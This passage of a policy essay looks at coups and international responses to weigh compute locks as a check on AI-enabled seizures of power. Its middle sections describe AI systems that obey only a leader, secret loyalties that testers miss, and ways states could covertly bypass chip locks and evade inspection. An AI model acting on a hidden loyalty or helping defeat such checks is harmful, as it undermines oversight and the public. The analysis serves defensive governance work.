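If c is 10 and v is 2, the officer joins once the coup seems more than 60% likely to succeed, even though they dislike it. Each officer who visibly joins raises the others' estimate of p. A small early lead can therefore grow quickly, which makes the first hours and broadcasts especially important.

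Officers can also stall by doing as little as possible. Suppose an officer who stalls loses 3 whoever wins. The same officer will now stall whenever the coup's chances seem to be between 30% and 90%, which covers most of the time when nobody knows what is happening. An officer who strongly opposes the coup (v = 10) never joins, and a committed supporter (v = −10) joins whatever the odds.

Singh draws on a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. The main case is Ghana, which had about ten coups (Anderson 2016). In the dataset, higher rank among plotters is strongly linked to success. Singh argues that this is because generals can more easily convince other officers that the outcome is settled.

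Two older explanations treat a coup either as a battle, which the side with more force wins, or as something more like an election, in which officers follow their own political preferences or the public's. The link with rank doesn't settle which explanation is right, because generals also command more troops and may know better what other officers want. The interviews are imperfect evidence too, since someone who joined the winners may later remember having expected them to win.

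### Moscow, August 1991

Moscow is a good test of the battle explanation because the plotters had nearly all the force. On the afternoon of 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials visited President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea, where the plotters had cut the telephones. They demanded that he declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers, and he refused. At six the next morning, a committee of eight, including the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, announced that it was in charge. The plotters wanted to stop a treaty, due to be signed on 20 August, that would have moved power from Moscow to the Soviet republics.

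The committee had not arrested Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic. KGB commandos were near his country house that morning, but nobody ordered them to seize him, and he drove to the Russian parliament building. Around midday he climbed onto a tank outside and read out an appeal against the coup. That evening the committee held a televised press conference at which the hands of Gennady Yanayev, the acting president, shook. State television news also showed Yeltsin on the tank. Although the plotters controlled the broadcasters, any officer watching could see that they had not won.

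Crowds gathered around the parliament, and some tank crews went over to Yeltsin. The committee planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August, but commanders of the KGB's Alpha unit and several generals would not go ahead. Three young men died that night in a confrontation with armoured vehicles nearby. The next morning, about 50 hours after the first broadcast, the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow. Gorbachev returned to the capital early on 22 August.

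The plotters caused the first delay by failing to arrest Yeltsin, and their commanders' hesitation then prolonged it. Yeltsin used the time to gather crowds and win over soldiers. A few more days would probably have helped him, because the plotters were losing support and had no second plan. But more time before the announcement would have helped the plotters, who could have arrested Yeltsin and found out which units would obey them.

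Popularity and expectations both plausibly explain why the coup failed, but firepower does not easily explain it. Yeltsin had won an election two months earlier, and many officers did not want to kill civilians for the committee. They could also see other officers holding back, which made it safer to do the same.

### Lima, April 1992

President Alberto Fujimori of Peru secured the army's support before he announced on television, late on Sunday 5 April 1992, that he was dissolving Congress, reorganising the courts and suspending the constitution. Troops and armoured vehicles surrounded Congress and the main courthouse. Soldiers occupied newspapers and broadcasters and confined opposition politicians to their homes. The armed forces' high command publicly endorsed the takeover. By Monday morning, an officer inclined to resist had good reason to expect that no others would join.

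The public also supported Fujimori. Peru was fighting the Shining Path guerrillas and had been through an economic collapse, and polls in the days after he closed Congress found that large majorities approved. All three explanations therefore predict the same result in Lima.

Hardly anything delayed Fujimori, and his opponents gained little from the time that followed. Members of Congress met in private and, 16 days after the takeover, swore in Vice President Máximo San Román as the lawful president, but the ministries and the military kept obeying Fujimori. A group of officers tried and failed to overthrow him in November. Foreign pressure helped bring about an election for a new assembly that month, but his supporters won it. He stayed in power until November 2000.

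A week's delay in April 1992 would not have changed much, because few of the people who could have stopped Fujimori by refusing to cooperate were undecided. If army officers had still been arguing on the Sunday evening of the coup, a week might have given Congress time to meet and officers time to learn that others shared their doubts.

### Seoul, December 2024

In South Korea, opponents of President Yoon Suk Yeol controlled the National Assembly. Late on 3 December 2024, Yoon declared martial law. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members request it, so the opposition had to get 151 of the 300 members into the chamber before soldiers could stop them from voting.

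The times below come from Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*, legal scholar Yoomin Won's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025), and a helicopter radio transcript in Kang and Kim's *On the day martial law was declared* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:23 or 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| 10:46 p.m. | The officer controlling Seoul's airspace refuses the helicopters' first request to enter |
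| 10:57 p.m. | The Assembly closes its entrances; police block the gates, and some members climb the walls |
| 11:11 p.m. | The helicopters get permission to enter |
| 11:40 p.m. | The first helicopters land behind the Assembly |
| 1:02 a.m. | All 190 members present vote to end martial law |
| 1:14 a.m. | A helicopter lands with more troops |
| About 2 a.m. | The troops have left |
| About 4:30 a.m. | Yoon's government lifts martial law |

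Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace, refused permission three times because the crews would not say clearly why they were coming. Won credits him with a delay of 40 minutes, as does Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?*. But in the transcript, the helicopters waited only 12 minutes, from 10:59 to 11:11, or 25 minutes counting from the first refusal at 10:46. Poor preparation probably explains some of the remaining delay. In The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Jong-dae*, the former lawmaker Kim Jong-dae blamed early setbacks in the operation, and the transcript includes a crew that forgot its flight log and soldiers who were slow to board.

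A short hold could still have mattered. If the second load of troops had landed 12 minutes earlier, they would have arrived just as the members were voting. But the first troops landed 82 minutes before the vote, and some broke into the building through the windows, so their actions on the ground must have mattered more than their arrival time.

Yoon told commanders to break down the doors and drag people out before enough members had arrived for a vote. The special forces commander stopped the troops from entering when field officers reported "We cannot proceed", according to The Korea Times (2024). Another Korea Times article (2024) reported that of 200 soldiers from the Capital Defense Command, about 40 got into the grounds and none into the main building. Thousands of citizens had begun marching to the Assembly within minutes of the declaration. The Defence Ministry later honoured 15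 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025).

Yoon had also sent troops to the election commission to look for evidence of fraud. An opposition lawmaker said that counterintelligence officers deliberately wasted time, partly by eating instant noodles at a convenience store. According to the same account, in The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024), a commander beat a major who objected and forced the major onto the bus. The stalling did not fully protect the commission. The Constitutional Court found that soldiers entered its headquarters, took the phones of staff on duty and recorded its computer systems.

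It is hard to tell who was resisting and who was waiting to see what happened. Won praises Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who told troops not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. One special prosecutor chose not to charge Cho because his response had been passive or amounted to refusal. A second team indicted him in August 2026, arguing that he had knowingly helped blockade the Assembly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. Won also says the police chief ignored orders to arrest lawmakers, but Newsday (2025) reported that the Constitutional Court removed the chief from office for having "actively disrupted" the Assembly's work by sending police there.

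Singh's theory would predict this ambiguity, since an officer who stalls can later claim to have been on either side. But some people in Seoul took a position before anyone could know who would win. The legal director of the counterintelligence command and all six colleagues in that office objected that searching the election commission would be unconstitutional. Their principles and legal training seem to explain their behaviour better than a guess about the winner. Yoon's approval rating had been around 20% for months, which probably made refusal easier too.

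Stalling by soldiers helped the National Assembly in Seoul because its members only needed time to vote. In Lima, soldiers had already closed Congress, so officers who did nothing would have left Fujimori in control.

The vote did not physically stop anyone. In 1952, another South Korean president ignored an Assembly vote to lift martial law, according to the constitutional law blog ICONnect. In 2024, the commander of the Capital Defense troops withdrew them after the vote, before Yoon announced that martial law was over. Because the vote was public and legally clear, it gave each officer a reason to leave and to expect that others would leave too.

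Yoon might have used the extra time if the members had been slower. Daum's *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed* cites Defense Ministry data for a force of about 1,500 troops. According to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*, an officer testified that Yoon wanted attempts to enter the Assembly to continue after the vote and spoke of declaring martial law two or three more times. Yoon's lawyers objected to the use of the officer's statements. If the testimony is right, the Assembly needed its members to act quickly as well as the soldiers to arrive late. The police at the gates helped Yoon by delaying the members.

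### What the courts decided

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. Yoon's side had argued that martial law was only a warning and did not last long. The court answered that the Assembly could vote quickly only because of "public resistance and the passive execution of duties by the military and police", according to the unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025).

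On 19 February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judge found that he had tried to establish unchecked power for a "considerable" time, according to AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). Yoon has appealed, and the special prosecutors are asking for the death penalty. The appeal court plans to rule on 26 January 2027, according to Hwang's *Two years after martial law* (2026). A separate seven-year sentence, mainly for using his bodyguards to obstruct his arrest, became final in July.

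On 4 December 2026, an appeal court cut another of Yoon's sentences from 30 years to 23. That case concerns drones he allegedly sent over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). His former defence minister also received 23 years. Former Prime Minister Han Duck-soo's sentence fell from 23 years to 15 in May (The Korea Times, 2026), and his case has since gone back to a lower court (The Korea Daily, *Cho Hee-dae*, 2026).

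These sentences increase the punishment that people can expect if they join another coup attempt and it fails. Colonel Cho's indictment may also make stalling less attractive, since an officer can no longer assume that holding back will be a defence. Some officers might therefore refuse openly, but others who are ordered to take part might decide they are safer making sure the coup succeeds.

### Days to decide, weeks to expire

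The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half (227) succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. That threshold is a convention and does not measure how long each attempt lasted, but it suggests how soon researchers expect the result to be clear. The French generals' revolt in Algiers in 1961 lasted about four days, and the Turkish attempt of 2016 was largely over by morning. Powell and Thyne's data leave out self-coups, which do not unseat the leader, so the 50% rate is little guide to the chances of someone like Fujimori or Yoon.

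Most operating licences would expire too late to affect events this fast. If a government seized a data centre with 80 days left on a quarterly licence, the chips could keep running for about 77 days after a crisis as long as Moscow's had ended. Weekly licences with staggered renewals would have three and a half days left on average, which is longer than the Moscow coup lasted. To interrupt the chips while officers were choosing sides, keyholders would need licences that lasted about a day, or a kill switch that worked before soldiers cut the site off.

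But a licence could influence officers before it expired. If every commander knew that the leader's AI systems would stop on Friday, and knew that the others knew it too, the leader would look less likely to win. A secret expiry date would not have this effect, nor would one that officers expected the leader's engineers to bypass.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

So far, every ruler has needed the cooperation of people who could refuse it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. If AI systems and robots could do the work of soldiers, officials and the wider workforce, a leader could replace them with machines loyal only to that leader. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, and the leader could eventually replace even the coup's supporters.

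If such systems had been in place that night in Seoul, an airspace controller built to obey the president would have let the helicopters in at 10:46. Robots would have had no field commander to report that they could not proceed. They would have gone ahead however many other units were holding back, like the committed supporter in the calculation above who joins whatever the odds.

The argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and on governments using it in their armed forces and ministries. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't think this AI would automatically be loyal to leaders. They expect pressure to make military and government AI follow the law, but worry that leaders would resist that pressure or that designers would leave the conflict unresolved. In one of their scenarios, engineers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state without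 settling which comes first.

AI could also make refusal more reliable. A system trained to require a lawful purpose might have delayed the helicopters longer than Colonel Kim did, and nobody could have beaten it into complying. Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups and buying military systems from several suppliers. It also warns that someone could build in a secret loyalty that testers would miss.

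A lock on compute would help if the AI systems loyal to the leader needed the locked chips. While the chips were idle, the leader would again depend on people, so a colonel's or a civil servant's refusal would matter for longer. A lock would do less against drones that carry their own chips, or against a leader who had used AI lawfully for months to plan the takeover. It would also help less if the state no longer employed enough people. A country that had dismissed most of its soldiers years earlier would be almost undefended once the chips stopped, and the keyholders would be under great pressure to restart them.

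The lock would help least against a government like Fujimori's, which already has the loyalty of its soldiers and officials and could close parliament without the chips. A few weeks' delay might even help such a government, which could arrest opponents while its engineers worked on the lock. Even a small loyal group can use delay to help its leader. In January 2025, Yoon's bodyguards held off investigators for a time, weeks after most of the army had failed him.

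Loyalty can fade over years. Fujimori's government collapsed in 2000 after television showed his intelligence chief bribing a congressman, and allies deserted him. He had needed those allies for the eight years after his 1992 self-coup, and machines could have replaced at least some of them. A compute lock that kept such a ruler dependent on people might be valuable even if nobody refused his orders at first, but it would have to hold for years.

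## How fast other states react: Kuwait, Crimea, North Korea, Niger

If a leader has the army's loyalty, as Fujimori did, anyone able to stop a seizure of compute is probably abroad. Foreign governments can condemn the seizure, which takes little effort, impose economic measures such as freezing money or cutting off trade, or act to reverse it, which usually means force. Economic measures can also stop a seizure, but only if the seizer can't carry on without what other states are withholding.

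In the cases below, day 0 is the day of the seizure.

### Kuwait, 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait at 2 a.m. on 2 August 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf Crisis*. About ten hours later, at 5 a.m. in Washington, the United States froze the Iraqi government's American assets and banned most trade with Iraq, under the White House's *Executive Order No. 12722* (1990). A second order blocked Kuwait's assets at the same hour, which kept Iraq from taking them, according to a letter from President Bush published by the White House.

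The UN Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait the same day, by 14 votes to none. Four days later, its *Resolution 661 (1990)* banned nearly all trade with Iraq and occupied Kuwait. The ban applied even to contracts signed and licences granted before that date. Keyholders of compute, however, could not revoke an operating licence already loaded into a chip.

American fighters set off for Saudi Arabia 34 hours after receiving the order, according to Michael's *The Persian Gulf War* (1994). GulfLINK's *Key Dates During Operations Desert Shield/Desert Storm* records the first aircraft arriving on day 6 and the first ground troops on day 7. These forces could help defend Saudi Arabia, but driving Iraq out of Kuwait required a much larger army. On day 119, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 678 (1990)* authorised force if Iraq had not left by 15 January. The air war began on day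 168, and the ground war began on day 206 and ended four days later.

This was a slow response under very good conditions. The US Department of Defense's *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) lists some of them: Iraq was almost completely isolated, Saudi Arabia had ports and airfields to lend, and the United States could move an army corps from Germany because the Soviet threat there had faded. In the first days, US officials did not know whether the Saudi king would invite American troops. The report, written by President Bush's own Defense Department, gives most of the credit to his leadership, but the practical advantages are a better guide to whether anyone could repeat the result.

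Iraq's engineers also used those months to lay minefields and build defences. The Department of Defense argued that waiting longer would have given Iraq more time to work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

### Crimea, 2014, and the Russian reserves, 2022

On the night of 22 February 2014, President Putin told the heads of Russia's security agencies that he had decided to start work on returning Crimea to Russia. Russian special forces seized the Crimean parliament building on 27 February (day 0). The European Court of Human Rights cites later Russian statements for both facts in *Ukraine v. Russia (re Crimea)* (2021).

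On day 7, European Union leaders condemned Russia's action and suspended talks with Moscow on visas and a new cooperation agreement. They threatened travel bans and asset freezes if negotiations produced nothing "within a limited timeframe", as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2014/145/CFSP* (2014) records. President Obama signed the first American sanctions order, the White House's *Executive Order 13660* (2014), the same day. He widened it on day 17 to cover the Russian government's actions. By then Russia had vetoed a Security Council draft that 13 of the 15 members supported, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Text Urging Member States Not to Recognize* (2014).

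The EU's first travel bans and asset freezes took effect on day 18 and covered 21 people (Council of the European Union, *EU adopts restrictive measures against actions threatening Ukraine's territorial integrity*, 2014). Russia signed the treaty of annexation on day 19. On day 22, Putin announced that Russia was completing the legal procedures (Kremlin, *Laws admitting Crimea and Sevastopol to Russian Federation*, 2014).

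Part of the delay came from doubt about what was happening in Crimea. Russia already had naval forces there under agreements with Ukraine, and it stayed within the agreed limits even as it nearly doubled its troops between late January and mid-March. The soldiers who took the buildings wore no insignia, and Moscow at first denied that they were Russian. The European Court of Human Rights did not rule until December 2020 that Russia had been in control.

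The promises in the Budapest Memorandum did little to speed up the response to Russia's annexation of Crimea. The United States and Britain called the annexation a blatant violation of the memorandum. Russia's foreign ministry replied that it had given its assurances to Ukraine's legitimate government, not to those who came to power after a "coup d'etat" (the Arms Control Association quotes the statement). A government that took over shared compute could use any change of government among its partners as a similar excuse.

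Western governments moved much faster when Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later, the leaders of the European Commission, the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy promised in a joint statement to stop Russia's central bank from using its foreign reserves to weaken the effect of their sanctions (European Commission, *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures*, 2022). Before the end of the month, Canada banned all dealings with the bank, effective immediately (Government of Canada, *Canada and G7 partners prohibit Russian Central Bank transactions*, 2022).

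This time Russia had gathered more than 150,000 troops in plain view, so other governments had weeks to prepare sanctions, and an attack on Kyiv was clearly an invasion. The Russian money they froze was already in their banks, so they could withhold it without sending anyone abroad. They could not freeze the gold Russia kept at home, and the freeze did not make the Russian army leave.

### North Korea, 2003 to 2006

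The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it with one day left. On 10 January 2003 (day 0) it revived the old notice and announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, so other states got one day of warning instead of three months.

At the end of December 2002, North Korea had expelled the international inspectors monitoring about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen bombs. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council on day 33. The council discussed it in April but could not agree even on a statement. North Korea later announced that it had extracted the plutonium, and in February 2005 it announced that it had nuclear weapons. It tested one on 9 October 2006, day 1,368.

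Five days after the test, the Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718. Its only earlier measure was a ban on missile-related trade in July 2006, after North Korea had test-fired missiles. The council therefore took five days to impose broad sanctions, counting from the test, or 1,373 days, counting from the withdrawal. The test was an unmistakable trigger for sanctions, but it came too late to be useful. The fuel rods were still in a known storage pond in January 2003, but by October 2006 the plutonium could have been anywhere in the country.

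Other states had good reasons to hesitate in 2003. North Korea's artillery could hit Seoul. China supplied much of North Korea's fuel and food but feared its collapse. The United States was about to invade Iraq. Washington and its partners had already used one of their few means of pressure in late 2002, when they stopped fuel oil deliveries because they believed North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea gave the cutoff as its reason for restarting its reactor. Withholding something from a state can give it an excuse, or a real motive, to break the rest of an agreement.

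### Niger, 2023

On 26 July 2023, Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum. Niger's regional bloc, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), held a summit four days later, on 30 July. It demanded that the soldiers restore Bazoum within a week and said it might use force if they didn't. According to ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2023), it also closed the borders with Niger, stopped trade and payments, and froze utility services, all with immediate effect. Nigeria had supplied about 70% of Niger's power, according to DW's *How will Niger benefit from lifted ECOWAS sanctions?* (2024).

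ECOWAS's one-week ultimatum expired on 6 August, and nobody intervened. On day 15 its leaders met again and ordered the bloc's standby force to deploy "to restore constitutional order". The summit's *Final Communique* (2023) also promised to keep all options open for a peaceful solution. The force never deployed. Mali and Burkina Faso, which also had military governments, had warned that they would treat an intervention in Niger as a declaration of war on themselves.

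ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions on day 213, with Bazoum still in detention. By then Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso had announced they were leaving the bloc. In July the leaders had recognised Bazoum as Niger's "legitimate elected President", but in its *Final Communique* (2024) ECOWAS called him the "former President". It also asked ministers to propose ways to finance and equip a regional force against terrorism. This suggests the standby force was not ready when the leaders ordered it into Niger six months earlier.

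The same bloc did use force in The Gambia in January 2017. ECOWAS troops crossed the border 41 days after President Yahya Jammeh rejected his election defeat, on the day his successor was sworn in. Jammeh left the country within two days. The Gambia is tiny, Senegal surrounds it on land, and the end of Jammeh's term gave everyone a fixed date to plan for.

### What makes a response fast

| Case | What the seizer took | Condemnation | Economic measures | Action that could reverse it | Did the response change the outcome? |
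|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1990 | A whole country | Day 0 | Day 0 (US freeze); day 4 (UN trade ban) | Day 168 | Yes, by day 210 |
| Crimea, 2014 | A peninsula | By day 7 | Day 18 (first EU asset freezes) | None | No |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Parts of a country, in an open invasion | By day 2 | Promised on day 2; in force from day 4 | Weapons for Ukraine, but no foreign armies | The reserve freeze did not end the invasion |
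| North Korea, 2003–2006 | Plutonium that had been under inspection | Day 33 (IAEA referral) | Day 1,373 (broad UN sanctions) | None | No |
| Niger, 2023 | The presidency | By day 4 | Day 4 | Ordered on day 15, never sent | No |

Five famous cases are too few to give odds, but they show that governments impose economic measures much faster than they use force. Economic measures often came within a week. Other states used force only in Kuwait, after five and a half months, and the governments that threatened to use it in Niger never did.

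A clear line mostly helped states take the early steps quickly. Governments imposed economic measures within days when Iraq sent tanks into Kuwait and when Russia openly invaded Ukraine in 2022. They argued over what had happened when soldiers without insignia appeared in Crimea and when North Korea gave disputed notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A clear line wasn't enough to bring force, though. Nobody doubted that there had been a coup in Niger, but other states didn't intervene militarily.

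Preparation mattered more than prior commitment. Governments reacted faster when they already had draft sanctions, the seizer's money in their banks, or troops next door. The United States fought for Kuwait without a treaty obliging it to. Ukraine had written assurances, but the response to the seizure of Crimea was sanctions on 21 people. ECOWAS's long-standing principle of "zero tolerance" for coups probably helped it agree on sanctions in four days, but it had no force ready to enforce that principle.

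Governments react more slowly when they depend on the seizer, because measures against it hurt them too. In 2014 much of Europe relied on Russian gas. ECOWAS's sanctions helped drive away three members with 17.4% of the bloc's population.

Nuclear weapons probably explain much of the difference between Kuwait and Crimea, although Kuwait was also easier because the coalition could fight Iraq in open desert. The Department of Defense warned in 1992 that future aggressors might wonder whether the war would have gone differently if Iraq had acquired nuclear weapons first. Russia had nuclear weapons in 2014 and a veto in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had voted with the majority in 1990.

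### Refusing to sign

Foreign keyholders would start with an advantage over the governments in the table. The EU needs all its members to agree before it can impose sanctions, so one hesitant government can hold up the rest. If a licence needs every keyholder's signature, one hesitant government is enough to let it expire, so the chips would stop even if ministers couldn't decide what to do about a seizure. But this works only if somebody has to decide to sign. If officials or software renew licences routinely, the chips would keep running for the seizer while ministers hesitated.

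The advantage also shrinks under looser rules. Under MacAskill's six-of-nine rule, four of the other eight founders would have to refuse to keep the model weights from an American government that had seized the data centres. All eight are American allies or close partners, and several have American troops on their soil. Any founder that used models from the same data centres would lose its own access by refusing. A few might decide, as ECOWAS eventually did, that they had more to lose from the dispute than the side that had seized control.

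Withholding chips or maintenance would take longer to work. If 1% of a data centre's chips failed each month and no replacements arrived, about 94% would still be working after six months. Iraq endured a near-total trade ban for more than five months without leaving Kuwait, and Niger's military rulers stayed in power through seven months of sanctions that included cuts to the country's electricity supply.

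The other keyholders would need a very long delay to reverse the seizure by force. A 60-day chip lock starting at the invasion of Kuwait would have failed 108 days before the air war against Iraq began. A 180-day lock would have failed only 12 days after the air war began, and before the ground war.

Force is hardly a realistic option against a great power. Nobody sent an army to take Crimea back from Russia, and the Netherlands and Japan seem even less likely to send troops to Virginia.

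But withholding can sometimes work even against a nuclear power. Britain had nuclear weapons when it and France landed troops at the Suez Canal in November 1956. The United States refused to support a loan that Britain needed to defend the pound. Britain agreed to a ceasefire within about two days of its first landings, and its last troops were gone by Christmas. The pressure worked because Britain needed American money at once and could not get it elsewhere, while the United States needed little from Britain.

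A compute lock could create that kind of dependence for as long as it held, if the seizer needed the chips immediately and had no others. But an American government could put pressure on the other keyholders in far more ways than Britain could on Washington in 1956. The lock would not protect the keyholders from that pressure, so they would have to withstand it until the attempt failed.

Published views on whether governments would act are mostly general. MacAskill lists possible threats against the United States but doesn't settle whether anyone would carry them out, and Aarne and Petrie leave open whether governments would use the time they had to react. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), predicting that rival states would sabotage any government's attempt to dominate the others through AI.

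That prediction is more plausible for rivals than for allies. China would have an obvious reason to stop an American attempt, while Canada would have to weigh its fear of the attempt against its dependence on the United States. FlexHEG's approvers could include rival powers, which would probably be quicker to refuse a signature than the nine partners in MacAskill's project. Rivals might also refuse during ordinary disputes, when nobody had seized anything.

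## Whether a bypass of governed chips would be noticed in time

A foreign government can refuse to sign only if it knows it has a reason to. If soldiers seize a data centre openly, the other keyholders will know within hours. But a government that already hosts the chips could try a *covert bypass*, working on the locks in secret while the site seems to run normally. It might break them before anyone abroad finds out.

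Because only delay after detection counts, a stronger lock always helps against an open seizure, but it helps against a covert bypass only if somebody finds out in time. Suppose again that the other keyholders need 50 days to respond, and that the chance of discovery is the same every day. If the lock holds for L days and discovery takes m days on average, the chance that they find out early enough is

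1 − e<sup>−(L − 50)/m</sup>

| Lock holds for | Open seizure | Covert bypass, discovery takes 15 days on average | Covert bypass, discovery takes 90 days on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | In time | 49% | 11% |
| 120 days | In time | 99% | 54% |
| 180 days | In time | Over 99% | 76% |

A 60-day lock would be just enough against an open seizure but nearly useless against a covert bypass that takes months to discover. Cutting the average discovery time from 90 days to 15 would help almost as much as doubling the lock's length.

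Aarne and Petrie describe several ways a state could secretly bypass the controls. It could compromise the chips during manufacture, tamper with them inside a known data centre, or move them to a secret one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered. If inspectors would catch 90% of tampering at known sites but only 30% of diversion to secret ones, the overall chance of catching a cheat is about 30%.

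### Reports from the chips

*Attestation* is a signed report from a chip about its own state, such as which low-level software it is running. Keyholders could request a report every few minutes, so attestation could reveal some bypasses the same day, probably sooner than any other source of warning.

The lock and the attestation may depend on the same hardware, so engineers who defeat one may be able to defeat the other. The keyholders would then keep receiving reassuring reports from chips they no longer control. Baker and colleagues think that built-in security could eventually give the most detailed view of what chips are doing, but they also list unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges. They suggest adding separate devices that watch the data passing between chips or measure their power use. The main value of these devices is that they would fail for different reasons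 than the built-in security. Baker and colleagues still expect that, until much more research is done, a determined state could probably get round both kinds of equipment.

Seals and inspections can reveal physical tampering only when somebody checks, and with the 60-day lock the check has to happen within ten days. If inspectors visit every 30 days and have a 50% chance of noticing the tampering on each visit, they have only a 17% chance of finding it within those ten days. Weekly visits would raise this to 61%.

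An inspection can miss diverted chips if the inspector is shown fake servers. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants in an alleged smuggling scheme prepared thousands of non-working replica servers for an audit in August 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Governed chips would make this harder, because an inspector could have each chip sign a fresh message, which a replica could not do.

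### Looking for chips from outside

Nobody has a complete *chip registry*, a record of who owns each chip and where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The large data centres that Epoch has mapped house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips could remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

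*Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a proposed American-Chinese deal, cites a more hopeful estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of today's stock would still be about 300,000 chips. To start a registry, Scher and colleagues (2025) consider having states declare their largest data centres within 10 days and smaller ones over the following month. But they warn in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that declaring in stages would give states more chances to hide chips.

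Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed every smaller one. This was only one test, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tried hard to hide it.

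Electricity records can reveal much smaller clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about as much power as 20 American homes. A cluster like this draws that power day and night, while most businesses use far less after closing. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used meter data to find illegal cannabis farms with loads of about this size, and eventually cut electricity theft by more than 80%.

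The number of false alarms would depend on how many ordinary buildings have equally steady loads. Parshall found that 0.8% of buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts had such loads in a sample of measured buildings, but only 0.002% did in a nationally representative model. The United States has about 492,000 buildings above that threshold, so the number of false alarms could be anywhere from 8 to about 3,700.

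Some clusters would not stand out in the records. Parshall estimates that inspectors would in many cases need to make around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as America's workplace safety agency makes, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network within two years. That might be soon enough to interrupt a slow training run by a private group, which is Parshall's main concern, but it would be far too late if a lock held for only a few months. A state attempting a bypass might also control the electricity company, and foreign keyholders could not then rely on the company's records.

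Power use at a known data centre is most informative when the chips are supposed to be idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. If the site still gives off that much heat after the chips' licence has expired, that suggests they are running without permission, but the same heat looks normal while the licence is valid.

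### People who might tell

Intelligence agencies would look for a secret AI project with spies and intercepted messages, as they do for secret weapons programmes, but AI work may be harder to spot. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes chips and data centres as the only inputs to AI research that leave a notable physical trace, and the research needs relatively few chips. Agencies also need orders to look. In June 2025 the think tank CNAS (2025) was still recommending that the US government make enforcing its export controls a top intelligence priority.

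An agency that finds evidence of a bypass may also keep it secret to protect its source. If it tells only its own government, the other keyholders may sign the next licence as usual.

Whistleblowers have the advantage of knowing what the work is for. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If 200 people know about a bypass and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With 20 people the chance is 10%, and a government would choose its 20 most loyal people. AI systems that can do engineers' work could shrink the group further.

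Keyholders can also warn others if a government tries to frighten them into signing. They could agree to send a message every day, so that a missed message would raise an alarm, or to use a hidden *duress signal* that means someone is forcing them. Both are easy to arrange, but they work only if the recipients take them seriously. In March 1942 the Germans captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator working for SOE, the British wartime sabotage service, and made him keep transmitting. He left out the security check meant to show he was free. SOE noticed the missing checks but carried on, and parachuted dozens more agents into German hands.

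### Chips reported lost

A government could also keep chips after falsely reporting them broken, burned or stolen. Keyholders would see the same gap in the registry if the report were true.

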